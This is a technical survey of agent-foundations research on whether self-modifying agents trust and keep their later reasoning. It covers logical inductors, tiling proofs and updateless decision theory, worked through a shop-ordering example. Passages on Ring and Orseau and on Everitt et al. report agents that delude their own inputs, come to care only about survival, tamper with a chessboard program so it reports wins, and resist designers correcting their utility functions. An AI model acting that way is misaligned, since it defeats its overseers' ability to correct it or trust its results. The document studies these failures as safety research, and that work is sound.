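On each turn, the agent estimates, given its actions so far, the value of taking action 0 and then doing whatever it later chooses. It does the same for action 1 and takes the action with the higher estimate. The traders in its logical inductor have access to the list of past actions. Without that list, they might be unable to identify which mathematical sentence describes the agent's situation.

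The proof also rescales utility on each turn, so that Eisenstat's theorem measures differences in utility relative to the most that could still be at stake. Theorems about logical inductors typically show only that some gap shrinks to zero, and without rescaling, the gap could shrink however badly the agent chose. For example, if turn t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ, everything from turn 10 onwards can change the total by at most 1/512, so even terrible choices would soon make almost no difference.

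Write Vₜ(me) for the agent's estimate, on turn t, of the value of leaving every choice from then on to itself. Write Vₜ(b, me) for its estimate of taking the specific action b and then choosing for itself. The key assumption is

Vₜ(me) ≈ Vₜ(a, me)

where a is the action that the agent's rule picks on turn t, and ≈ again means that the difference shrinks to zero. If the agent values its best action at 0.7, it should also value "I take whatever I take" at about 0.7. This must hold even in histories where something else chose the last few actions, up to a fixed number c, and the differences must shrink at a rate that an efficient program can bound.

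The alternatives in the theorem are rules that an efficient program can calculate from the turn number alone, such as "supplier A in even weeks, supplier B in odd weeks". Call such a rule a *timetable*, and let b₁, b₂ and so on be its next actions. The conclusion is that for every timetable,

Vₜ(me) ≥ Vₜ(b₁, b₂, …, b_c, me)

except for a shortfall that shrinks to zero. In the terms of the formal definition, the possible edits install a timetable for c turns and then return control to the agent. In the long run, the agent expects to gain almost nothing from any of these edits.

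### How the proof works

For a single turn, the proof has two steps:

1. Vₜ(me) ≈ Vₜ(a, me), by the assumption.
2. Vₜ(a, me) ≥ Vₜ(b₁, me), because the agent picks the action with the higher estimate.

So the agent values its own choices at least as highly as following the timetable once. To extend this to two turns, the proof has to show that after b₁ the agent would rather choose for itself than take b₂. That choice belongs to turn t + 1, so the agent reasons about the estimates it will have then:

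3. Vₜ(b₁, me) ≈ Eₜ(Vₜ₊₁(b₁, me)), since today's estimate is close to the expected later estimate.
4. Vₜ₊₁(b₁, me) ≈ Vₜ₊₁(b₁, a′, me), where a′ is the action the agent would pick after b₁. This is the assumption again, for a history in which the timetable chose the last action.
5. Vₜ₊₁(b₁, a′, me) ≥ Vₜ₊₁(b₁, b₂, me), by the agent's rule of choice on turn t + 1.
6. Eₜ(Vₜ₊₁(b₁, b₂, me)) ≈ Vₜ(b₁, b₂, me), which brings the comparison back to the present.

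These steps show that two turns of the timetable are worth no more than one, and that one is worth no more than the agent's own choices. Each repetition of steps 3 to 6 adds another turn, up to the limit set by c.

For example, suppose that this Thursday the shop's program values ordering from A at 0.70 and ordering from B at 0.64, and the timetable lists B. The program values making its own choice at about 0.70, so it rates following the timetable this week as worse. If it ordered from B anyway, it expects that next Thursday it would value its position at about 0.64 and order from whichever supplier it then valued more. It can't value the timetable's order for that week above its own choice, so it values following the timetable for both weeks at no more than about 0.64.

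On turn t, the agent needs to know only that a′ will be the better action by estimates it already trusts. It doesn't have to work out what a′ will be. This is the kind of reasoning the Vingean principle calls for, although it works only because of the assumption in step 4. Diffractor also admitted to not having checked very rigorously the argument's claim that when two later estimates approach each other, today's expectations of them do too.

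### An environment that punishes the predicted action

In an ordinary history, traders usually enforce the assumption. If "whatever I take" cost less than the specific action the agent was about to take, a trader could buy the first and sell the second. Once the agent had acted, the two would be the same thing, and the trader would keep the difference in price.

Diffractor describes an environment where this fails. The environment contains a simulation of the agent and gives a reward of 0 for the action the simulated agent takes and 1 for the other action. The agent always does what its simulation does, so it always gets 0 and learns to value "whatever I take" at 0.

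But the agent values each specific action at about ½. Let p be the probability it gives to taking action 0. Each action pays 1 if the simulated agent takes the other one, so the estimated value of action 0 is 1 − p and that of action 1 is p. If p were well above ½, the agent would prefer action 1, and a logical inductor would learn that p was too high. The reverse would happen if p were well below ½, so p and both estimates stay close to ½.

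A trader would like to sell shares in whichever action the agent is about to take. But the agent's choice depends on a tiny difference between the two prices, and a trader's orders can't jump when prices change slightly.

The agent now prefers installing the timetable "always 0", which it values at about ½, to continuing to choose for itself and getting 0. The edit is sensible as long as the environment keeps simulating the old code. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller creates a similar gap, since each particular box can look worth 50 cents while "the box I buy" is worth −25 cents. Eisenstat's assumption excludes such cases.

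### Causal decision theory in the formula

Eisenstat's agent evaluates an action by calculating the utility formula with that action put in. Any simulation of the agent inside the formula gives the same output whichever action is put in. CDT treats a prediction that has already been made in the same way, and the agent shares CDT's faults. In a series of Newcomb's problems, it learns to take both boxes because it can calculate what its other choice would have paid in past rounds.

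With the same recalculation, the agent would also learn to refuse the honest researcher's demand for $100 million, which an EDT agent pays. An agent that wrongly believed an option worth 10 was worth less than 5 could correct the mistake by putting that option into the formula. But the theorem does not cover most of the problems that led people to updateless decision theory, because those involve predictions that vary with the agent's policy.

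Without a formula, an agent could estimate the value of an action from conditional probabilities, as EDT does. It would take the price of a contract that pays the utility only if the agent takes the action, and divide that price by the probability that it takes the action. If that probability is 0.5, an error of 0.001 in the price changes the estimate by 0.002. If the probability is 0.001, the same error changes the estimate by 1, the whole range of possible utilities.

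The proof has to evaluate sequences that the agent would not normally choose. Some agents *explore* by occasionally acting at random to learn about actions they would otherwise avoid. But the probability of following a particular sequence by chance falls quickly with its length, so such an agent is very unlikely to follow a long one.

### Alternatives that the agent can simulate

The proof replaces "what the timetable picks" with a specific 0 or 1, so the agent must be able to calculate the timetable's actions in advance. The theorem therefore covers the edits "always A" and "always B", but not "pick the cheaper" when the prices aren't yet known, or a rule that depends on the agent's own later estimates. Diffractor considered this requirement a severe restriction that avoids almost all the hard parts of tiling, because an agent can't simulate a successor about as powerful as itself.

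The assumption about altered histories is demanding too. An agent tends to judge the results of its usual actions accurately but those of its rare actions poorly. After following someone else's timetable for several turns, it is in a situation it would never have chosen, yet the assumption requires it to judge its next action correctly there. Other obstacles Diffractor identifies include forgetting, an agent's difficulty in referring to itself after a rewrite, and the lack of feedback on rewrites it never tries.

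### The receding island

The number of turns c is fixed, but an agent that runs for a long time may need to trust itself over longer and longer periods. Each extra turn adds another approximate step to the proof. Suppose that on turn t, each step may be wrong by up to 1/t. Over 10 turns, the total error is at most 10/t, which is 0.01 on turn 1,000 and shrinks as t grows. But if the period is t/2 turns, half as long as the agent has already run, the total error can be (t/2) × (1/t) = ½, however large t is.

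The errors might also shrink more slowly for later steps. If the agent adds one new step each day, but needs 2ᵗ days to become accurate about the step it added on day t, it may never be accurate enough about all the steps at once.

Diffractor compares this to swimming to a distant island that keeps receding. Someone on the shore may be confident that she would reach the island if she kept swimming, and that reaching it would be better than staying on land. But she isn't quite certain that at each stroke she would keep swimming rather than let herself drown for some unknown reason. Over enough strokes, these small doubts can add up to a reason to stay on the shore.

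### Looking one turn ahead

A second attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, appeared by August 2018. On each turn, its agent chooses an action x and a program π to take over on the next turn. The program can be a continuation of the agent itself. The agent picks the pair with the highest value of

Eₙ(U | I take x)

where U is the utility of taking x on turn n and then handing over to π. This agent therefore follows EDT.

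One of the argument's four assumptions is that, given that the agent takes a specific action, "whatever I do" is worth as much as that action. The EDT agent satisfies this assumption even in the environment that punishes the predicted action. Given that it takes action 0, it expects its simulation to do the same, so it assigns a value of 0 to action 0, action 1 and "whatever I do". A reader pointed out that an ordinary learning agent would also satisfy the assumption if it came to believe that its action caused the predictor's response.

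Another assumption is *fairness*, which means that outcomes depend on what an agent does, not on how it decides. Formally, learning that the agent itself takes an action must not change the expected utility of that sequence of actions. The punishing environment is unfair to the agent, because action 0 is worth about ½ when someone else puts it into the formula but 0 given that the agent chooses it.

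A commenter objected that fairness needs no separate assumption if utility is a function of actions alone. The reply was that such a function can still contain a fixed predictor of this particular agent, so the agent's choice can be evidence about how the function works. The commenter accepted this.

The agent must also be able to copy other programs' moves, which the post calls "strategy stealing". Suppose the environment rewards a particular dance and the agent is unsure of the steps. Another program can perform them, so the agent has a reason to hand control to that program even though the environment is fair. If the agent could calculate the program's next step, it could make that step itself and keep its own way of choosing.

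The last assumption is that the agent trusts its next estimates even after supposing that some sentence φ is true:

Eₙ₋₁(Eₙ(U) | φ) = Eₙ₋₁(U | φ)

Suppose that on Monday the agent estimates that taking x and handing over to a rival program is strictly better than taking x and continuing as itself. By Tuesday, it will have calculated the rival's move and which program the rival would hand over to next, so it could copy both. By Tuesday's estimates, the agent's own choice is at least as good as copying the rival, and by fairness, copying the rival is worth as much as letting the rival act. So by Tuesday's estimates, switching cannot have been better than continuing as itself.

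The agent can prove this on Monday. If it trusts Tuesday's estimates on the supposition that it takes x, it must agree with them on Monday, which contradicts the original supposition. An agent that maximises expected utility and resolves ties in favour of continuing will therefore hand over only to agents of the same kind at every turn.

Each agent only has to look one turn ahead, which might prevent errors from building up as they do in the island case. This remains a hope, because the proof uses exact equalities that a logical inductor satisfies only approximately. The proof also fails if the agent explores, because exploring means sometimes taking an action that isn't the best. But without exploration, the agent's conditional estimates for actions it never takes can become meaningless. The agent also compares only programs from a limited list, and a commenter noted that all of them could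 be far from optimal.

### Trusting later estimates about unsettled sentences

The sharpest objection in the comments was to the assumption about φ. The post acknowledged that this assumption is false in general, but suggested that it holds if, by turn n, the agent is certain of φ exactly when φ is true, and called this extremely plausible for logical inductors in the limit. The commenter replied that logical inductors don't behave this way, since they never become certain of a true sentence that their theory can't prove.

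The equation can fail when φ is still unsettled on turn n. Suppose φ has an even chance of being true, and U is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. If φ is unsettled on turn n, the agent's estimate of U on that turn will be ½ whether or not φ is true. The left side of the equation is then ½, but the right side is 1, because φ guarantees a utility of 1. If the agent learns whether φ is true before making its turn n estimate, both sides are 1.

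The commenter proposed moving the supposition inside the later estimate:

Eₙ₋₁(Eₙ(U | φ)) = Eₙ₋₁(U | φ)

In the example, both sides of this version equal 1 even if φ is still unsettled. But the post's author answered that this version wouldn't support the proof. The agent supposes on Monday that it takes x, then reasons about the estimates it would have on Tuesday in that case, so the supposition has to stay outside Tuesday's estimate.

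The proof needs the original assumption only when φ is "I take x". The agent sees its own action before it chooses again, so φ is no longer in doubt. The commenter pointed out that φ must be settled by turn n, not just at some later time, and the author agreed. The objection therefore weakens the general principle more than the proof. The author later reported being less confident that the principle holds for every supposition.

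## Actions that damage or rewrite the agent's own reasoning (2011–2021)

The theorems about trusting later actions assume that the later reasoning will happen. An agent that can affect its own hardware, inputs or code can't assume this, because its actions today may determine whether that reasoning happens. Demski and Garrabrant describe such an agent as one more physical system, with parts that can work against each other.

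### Three offers on Monday

Suppose the shop's program will order from the cheaper supplier on Thursday, at an average cost of £80. On Monday it receives three offers, each of which would save the shop £10 straight away.

| Offer | What happens on Thursday | Average cost of the crate | Cost after the £10 saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None accepted | The program picks the cheaper supplier | £80 | £80 |
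| A cheaper server | The server is offline, and the shop buys a crate in a hurry | £150 | £140 |
| A free price feed | The feed always reports £60 for supplier B, so the program orders from B | £100 | £90 |
| Free ordering software | The software has a bug and picks the dearer supplier | £120 | £110 |

The server would stop the program's Thursday computation, the feed would corrupt its inputs, and the software would replace its code. The program should decline all three offers. But if it reasons only that its Thursday computation will choose well, it expects the crate to cost £80 whatever it does on Monday, so each offer seems to reduce the total to £70.

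### What trust could mean here

Formal definitions of trust mostly leave out actions that damage or rewrite the agent's own reasoning. Demski and colleagues assume that the hardware runs the software faithfully, and in their 2025 model every self-modification is certain to work. There seems to be no standard definition of trust for an agent that can break its own later reasoning, but three candidates can be compared.

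An agent could trust its later computation *on condition that it runs intact*. In the shop, this means that if the Thursday run executes its present code on accurate prices, the Monday run expects it to do at least as well as any fixed order. This is true, but it remains true if the Monday run accepts the cheaper server, so it gives no reason to decline. To decide, the program also needs the probability r that the server will be online. The average cost of moving is

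80r + 150(1 − r) − 10 = 140 − 70r

pounds, which is no more than £80 only if r is at least 6/7.

The condition that the server is running can also carry misleading information. Suppose the server fails exactly when B charges £140. Given that it is running, B must be charging £60, so the Thursday run looks even better than before. Yet moving to this server costs £95 on average, because half the time the shop has to buy a crate for £150.

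Another candidate is trust in an *abstract computation*. The rule "pick the cheaper" is a mathematical function, and its output for a given pair of prices is the same even if no machine calculates it. This makes it easy to say what the agent trusts, but accepting any of the three offers would leave that trust intact. If the server is offline, the function still has the right output, but nobody places the order. If the feed is false, the function gives the right answer for the wrong prices. If the software is replaced, the old function is unchanged, but a different one places the order.

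The remaining candidate, which Demski and colleagues use, is a *preference* between leaving the later choice alone and changing it. It compares what actually happens in each case, so a Monday run with accurate beliefs declines all three offers. A commenter on *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* applied the same comparison to an AI system that could replace its deduction engine with a pseudo-random one. The system would deduce that its decisions after the replacement would be pseudo-random and rarely give the best result, so it would almost never make the replacement. The commenter saw no need for the system to prove its own consistency first. But the system must still forecast how well it will do if it keeps its present engine, and the Löbian obstacle prevents a proof-based agent from making that forecast.

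An agent's preference also depends on the costs or savings that come with interfering, as well as on its opinion of its later reasoning. If the faulty software saved £50 instead of £10, installing it would cost £70 on average, and the program would accept. By this definition it wouldn't trust its Thursday run, although it expected that run to choose perfectly. Conversely, if a power cut were going to stop the Thursday run anyway, editing its code would have no effect, and the definition would count the program's indifference as trust. The result also depends on which changes are considered, and someone who lists only edits to the code will overlook the server, which looks like an ordinary purchase.

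The preference seems to be the best guide to what the agent will do on Monday. Conditional trust is closer to what people usually mean by confidence in their later judgement, but an agent can't act on it without estimating whether the condition will hold.

### Names, memory and missing feedback

Eisenstat's 2018 theorem about logical inductors covers only edits that set a few of the agent's actions and then return control to it, so the agent is not damaged. Extending the theorem to rewrites of the agent's reasoning faces three obstacles.

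After an agent rewrites its own code, its description of itself may refer to the wrong program. Eisenstat's agent gives its traders a list of its past actions, but an agent can instead describe those actions as "whatever this program chose". If that description contains the program's old code, then after a rewrite it still refers to what the old code would have done. The shop's program would then be calculating the value of one history while its new code produced another. One repair is to define the tenth action as the choice of whichever program is tenth in the chain of rewrites, so that the description still refers to the agent after each rewrite.

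A successor that forgets past actions gives less reliable estimates. Suppose the program remembers only its last three orders and assumes it chose all earlier ones in its usual way. It is considering a timetable that would fix its orders for ten weeks, and it consults the estimate it would make in week 6. By then it will have forgotten its week 1 order and will assume it chose that order in its usual way, so its estimate will describe a history in which it started the timetable late. The proof of Eisenstat's theorem relies on such later estimates, so it can cover only about as many turns as the agent explicitly remembers. This resembles the problem of the forgotten spaghetti dinner, except that here the agent needs the missing information to evaluate a plan.

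The agent also gets no feedback about rewrites it never tries, so it can't correct its estimates of them. If the shop's program wrongly predicts that a new search routine would ruin its orders, it won't install the routine, and the error will go uncorrected. Trying rewrites at random is a poor remedy, because a bad one could remove the part of the program that learns from the results.

### Agents that are part of their environment

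Some earlier models had made the agent's inputs, code and memory part of the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau started from AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment. They added a "delusion box" that lets the agent set its own inputs to any value. They also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, a condition they called "mortality".

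Ring and Orseau compared an agent that maximises reward with agents that seek a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. Each could use a "delusion box" to alter its own inputs, which undermined the aims of all but the knowledge-seeker. An agent that receives its reward through its inputs can use the box to get the highest reward on every turn. After that, the main threat to its reward is a change to its code. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable circumstances, such an agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive, meaning to keep its code intact. A knowledge-seeker has no comparable use for the box, because inputs it made up teach it nothing about the world.

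The reward-maximiser has no reason to change its code, so by the formal definition it trusts its later self with respect to such changes. But this trust does not ensure that it will do the work the rewards were meant to encourage.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, showed that when the environment can alter an agent's memory, there are environments in which only truly random behaviour is optimal. For example, suppose an agent has to turn left once and right once, in either order, but the environment wipes its memory after the first turn. An agent that follows a fixed rule makes the same turn both times and always fails, while one that tosses a coin before each turn succeeds half the time.

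*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that are part of their environment. The environment computes the agents and can modify them, within its own limits of time and space. Fallenstein and Soares used a similar model for their agents that approve rewrites by proof.

### Which agents protect their goals

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recommends removing self-editing actions from an agent's options, but points out that this blocks only direct self-editing. The agent could still build a second agent to modify it, and no simple filter would catch every plan of that kind. The designer therefore also has to remove the agent's motive for changing itself.

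An older argument held that an agent would have no motive to change its goals anyway, because keeping them means its future self will go on working towards them. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues tested this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. On each turn, their agent picks an action in the world and either the policy that will make its next choice or the utility function that its next policy will serve. Utility is between 0 and 1 on each turn, and each turn counts γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 on every turn gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

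In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. It finds a bug that lets it change its utility function to "always 1". Suppose that, by the original function, careful play scores an average of 0.5 a turn and the careless play that would follow the change scores 0.1. Whether the agent makes the change depends on how it values the future.

| Kind of agent | Whose utility function judges the future? | Whose policy does it expect to follow? | Value of changing | Value of not changing |
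|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future self's | Its present or future self's | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Its present self's | Its present self's | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present self's | Its future self's | 1 | 5 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change. The hedonistic agent makes it because it will then be perfectly satisfied with any game. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it will afterwards care only about surviving, much like Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it overlooks the effect on its future moves. It might make the change by accident, as a Mars rover that ignores such effects might drive into a rock and damage its own computer.

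Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The proof considers one turn at a time. If the new policy did worse after some observation that the agent considered possible, installing it would lower the expected value of the present action, so an optimal agent would have chosen something else. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. His result is weaker because it holds even for ignorant agents, which might equally well follow a different policy. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

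They concede that a realistic agent's good performance is nearly true by definition. The result is useful mainly because it identifies what an agent needs to protect its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions: the agent must judge future scenarios by its current utility function, it must predict how a modification will affect its future policy, and the utility function must not itself favour modifications.

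The theorem also assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on its modifications, which rules out cases like Newcomb's problem. The theorem covers only situations the agent can reach, so the agent may install code that would act terribly in other situations. This could matter if someone then tampered with the agent's surroundings.

The theorem covers the offer of replacement code, and the offer of the server if the shop's program knows that moving there will leave it unable to act. It doesn't cover the third offer, the false feed. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Likewise, if the shop's program calculates its utility from reported prices, it may accept a false feed that lists every crate from B at £60.

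Protecting a goal also causes problems. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will prefer to stop the learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since trying apparently inferior actions lowers its expected utility.

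### Small errors that grow

Everitt's agent always chooses the action it calculates to be best. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but allows four kinds of imperfection. The table gives the largest total that an agent might lose from turn t onwards. In the first three rows, γ is 0.9, so no agent could lose more than 10.

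| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices may be worth up to ε less than the best | The smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | With ε = 0.1: 0.1 on turn 1, 1 on turn 23, 10 on turn 45 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε a turn | 2ε/(1 − γ) | With ε = 0.01: 0.2 on any turn |
| Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | With ε = 0.01: about 1.7 on any turn |
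| It discounts the future too steeply | A longer formula, which doesn't depend on t | With γ = 0.9 where 0.99 is correct: about 87 out of a possible 100 on any turn |

Only the bound for imperfect choices grows with time, and it grows exponentially. A loss of δ on turn t counts as γᵗ⁻¹δ on turn 1. The agent's first choice, which includes its choice of new code, is within ε of the best, so γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

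A chain of programs comes close to the bound. Suppose the right action is worth 1 on every turn and the wrong one 0. Each program installs the next. The first 44 take the right action, and all the later ones take the wrong action. On turn 1, the failure is so distant that the agent loses only 0.097 out of 10, which is within the permitted 0.1. By turn 10 the loss is 0.25, so the program running then no longer meets the standard the first one met. On turn 45, the agent loses everything it could still have gained.

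An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would apply its original standard again on turn 10 and stay within 0.1 of the best, provided that its fixed program is nearly optimal in every situation. A fixed program that met the standard only on turn 1 could contain an instruction to go wrong on turn 45, and would then do just as badly.

Agents with imperfect knowledge don't decay in this way, because they never install code they judge to be worse, even though their judgment is slightly mistaken. Their losses can still be large, as the impatient agent shows. These losses also don't depend on an unlucky pattern of errors. Tětek and colleagues give a case with random errors in the utility function where the agent still loses, on average, a quarter of the worst-case amount.

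How worrying the exponential result is depends on why the agent discounts. Judged from turn 1 by its own discounted measure, the agent never loses more than ε, so the result matters little if its designers also care less about later turns. But they may discount only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, and still care about turn 45 as much as turn 1. Weaker discounting delays the decay. If the agent again tolerates a loss of 1 per cent of the maximum but γ is 0.99, the chain of programs can fail completely on turn 460 instead of turn 45. The same proof suggests that the loss would not grow over a fixed period without discounting, a case that Tětek and colleagues left for later work.

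The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe. If ε is 0.1, the agent could install code that earns nothing after an observation that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, since the average loss is less than 0.1. Tětek and colleagues add that even for a perfect agent, Everitt's theorem holds only with probability 1, not in every conceivable case. This correction seems to matter only if the agent assigns zero probability to some possible observation, which Everitt's model doesn't allow.

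These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will decay. They assume that the agent can make any rewrite on any turn, that it runs forever and that nobody corrects it. They also put a strict limit on each error, whereas a real system might make mostly tiny errors and a few large ones. In their model, rewriting is separate from acting on the world, but they note that it may be impossible to define which actions count as self-modification for an agent that is part of its environment.

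An agent that knew about its own errors might be more reluctant to rewrite itself. But Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about those errors would be prone to the same errors.

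## A self-trust theorem for updateless agents (2025)

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents does not cover Newcomb's problem or similar problems. Updateless decision theory (UDT) handles many of these, and a UDT agent should have no reason to bind itself in advance. But Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem showing that such an agent would choose not to modify itself when they wrote *Understanding Trust* in 2025. They gave three such theorems and a variant, and described them all as mathematical sketches.

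These agents maximise expected utility and don't need to prove that an action is safe before taking it. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He would rather prove safety properties of a system as a whole and then check what happens when the assumptions aren't exactly true.

### Edits and their harmless twins

Some actions in the 2025 model are *self-modifying*, meaning that taking one forces the agent to respond in a particular way to other observations. For example, if the shop's program installs "always A" on Monday, it will order from supplier A on Thursday whatever supplier B charges. Demski and colleagues write mod(*a*) for the set of observation–action pairs that a self-modifying action *a* forces.

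Every edit a has a *twin*, written â, which looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, if a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the twin is pretending to do so.

Suppose that policy π responds to observation o with the edit a. The following rule replaces the edit with its effects:

elim(π, o, a)(o′) =

- â, if o′ is o
- a′, if the pair (o′, a′) is in mod(a)
- π(o′), otherwise.

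Applying the rule until no edits remain gives the *effective policy*, eff(π), which behaves in the same way from outside. In the shop, it looks like this:

| Observation | Policy as written | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Install "always A" | Pretend to install it |
| Thursday, B charges £60 | Order from B | Order from A |
| Thursday, B charges £140 | Order from A | Order from A |

The effective policy has to exist and be unique, so the model excludes some combinations of edits. If one edit forces an order from A on Thursday and another forces an order from B, there may be a *race condition*, where the result depends on which edit the rule replaces first. The rule also never finishes if edits form a loop, such as when a Monday edit forces a Tuesday edit that forces the Monday edit again.

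Edits also can't depend on the current policy, so "do the opposite of what I would have done" isn't allowed. Every edit must be certain to work, which excludes an installation that fails one time in ten. Demski and colleagues weren't convinced that this was the best way to handle the problem. They had avoided an explicit notion of time or causation, in keeping with UDT, but their restrictions reintroduce one, since an edit can't change an action the agent has already taken. In *understanding trust project update* (2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper in which the agent believes every action has some chance of disrupting its computation.

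### Choosing the whole policy at once

The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a complete policy in one calculation. Like the 2018 argument about looking one turn ahead, it assumes fairness. A fair world may punish agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. The formal assumption, *Policy Fairness*, is that for any policies π₁ and π₂,

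if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π\* = π₁) = E(u | π\* = π₂)

Here π\* is the agent's own name for its policy, so "π\* = π₁" means "I follow π₁". The expectations come from the agent's prior, so the assumption is about what the agent believes.

The theorem is that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy π that contains edits. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains none.
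2. Replacing edits in eff(π) therefore changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. This means that π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, so by fairness they have the same expected utility.

So for every policy with edits, there is an equally good one without them. In the shop, installing "always A" costs £100 on average, and so does pretending to install it and then ordering from A.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no decision point really trusts another. Even if the agent repeats the calculation on Thursday, it does no significant reasoning about its other choices. They also think it is infeasible to build a powerful agent that settles all its responses in one enormous calculation.

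### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, while uncertain about the others. Because of this, it can get stuck in a poor combination of choices, as it does with the two buttons. The second theorem rules this out with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Let ρ be the policy the agent actually follows, written out in full. The assumption is that for any policy π,

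if E(u | π\* = π) ≥ E(u | π\* = ρ), then E(u | π\*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π\*(o) = ρ(o)) for every o

In words, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its responses must also look at least as good when the agent considers that response by itself. The two-button example violates this condition when the agent is confident enough that its other press will be red. Pressing green twice is then the better policy, but a single red press looks better than a single green one.

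Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers an edit. Suppose it did at some observation o, so that ρ(o) is an edit that beats every ordinary action there. By fairness, eff(ρ) is as good as ρ. By Policy Coordination, eff(ρ)'s response to o must then be at least as good as the edit. But that response is an ordinary action, which is a contradiction.

Demski and colleagues criticise their own theorem because the agent's trust in itself comes from a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that its decisions are good, and its decision procedure does almost nothing to justify that trust.

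### The five assumptions of the third theorem

The third theorem also concerns UDT 1.0, but its agent reasons about how it will make the other decision. The approach drew on work that Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen did as interns at MIRI.

Suppose the agent is choosing a response to o and will choose another to o′. Let m be an edit available at o. Write

- V(x) = E(u | π\*(o) = x), the value of action x at o
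- V(x, y) = E(u | π\*(o) = x and π\*(o′) = y), the value of x at o together with y at o′
- V′(y) = E(u | π\*(o′) = y), the value of y at o′.

In what follows, x ranges over the ordinary actions at o, and y over the actions at o′.

The proof also uses two descriptions of a later action. S is the action with the highest V′(y), which is what UDT 1.0 chooses at o′. J is the later action in the best pair, so it maximises max_x V(x, y). An agent can use these descriptions without knowing which actions fit them, just as someone can refer to "the cheaper supplier" without knowing which one is cheaper.

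The five assumptions are:

1. *Limited Self-Modification.* Each edit forces one ordinary action at one other observation. In symbols, mod(m) = {(o′, f)}, where o′ is not o and f is not an edit.
2. *Fine-Grained Fairness.* An edit is worth as much as its twin would be if the agent's policy already included the forced action: V(m) = V(m̂, f).
3. *Faith in Joint Argmax.* If the agent supposes only that its later action is J, it expects at least as much as from the best pair of specific actions: max over x of V(x, J) ≥ max over x and y of V(x, y).
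4. *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the best later action considered by itself is also part of the best pair: p(S = J) = 1.
5. *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0: p(π\*(o′) = S) = 1.

Demski and colleagues state the third assumption for any set of first actions, but the proof needs it only for the ordinary ones.

The first assumption excludes even "always A", because that edit changes the program's response to both of B's possible prices. The program could still install "order from A if B charges £60", which changes its response to only one price. Demski and colleagues call these limits severe and expect that later theorems can loosen them considerably. They also expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.

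### The chain of inequalities

The proof starts with the value of the edit and replaces it, step by step, with something at least as large.

1. V(m) = V(m̂, f), by Fine-Grained Fairness. Limited Self-Modification ensures that there is only one forced action to consider.
2. V(m̂, f) ≤ max over x of V(x, f), because the twin is one of the ordinary actions.
3. max over x of V(x, f) ≤ max over x and y of V(x, y), because f is one of the possible later actions.
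4. max over x and y of V(x, y) ≤ max over x of V(x, J), by Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent now supposes only that its later action fits a description.
5. max over x of V(x, J) = max over x of V(x, S), by Action Coordination.
6. max over x of V(x, S) = max over x of V(x), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent already knows that it will do S, so supposing it adds nothing.

So V(m) is no higher than the value of the best ordinary action, and the agent does not strictly prefer the edit. Demski and colleagues say the result satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent needs to know only that its later action will be the output of UDT 1.0, not which action that is.

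The variant, in an appendix, compares an edit with its own twin. Instead of Action Coordination, it assumes that learning how the agent responds to one observation never changes its best response to another. The two buttons violate this assumption whatever the agent believes, because the best press is always the same color as the other press. Action Coordination is less demanding. It holds for the two buttons if the agent gives red a probability below two-thirds, since green is then the better press both by itself and as part of a pair.

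### Actions the agent is certain it will not take

The value V(x) is a conditional expectation, which is usually calculated by dividing by the probability of the condition. The division is impossible if that probability is zero, and this affects several of the assumptions. For instance, if the agent is certain that it will never choose f at o′, Fine-Grained Fairness compares the edit with a quantity that has no standard definition. Yet this is the case in which an edit would change the agent's behaviour most.

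One could assign such quantities values by convention, but the last two steps of the proof might then fail. Those steps replace one description of the later action with another because the agent is certain that both refer to the same action. The agent remains certain of this after conditioning on any event with positive probability, but may not after conditioning on an event with probability zero.

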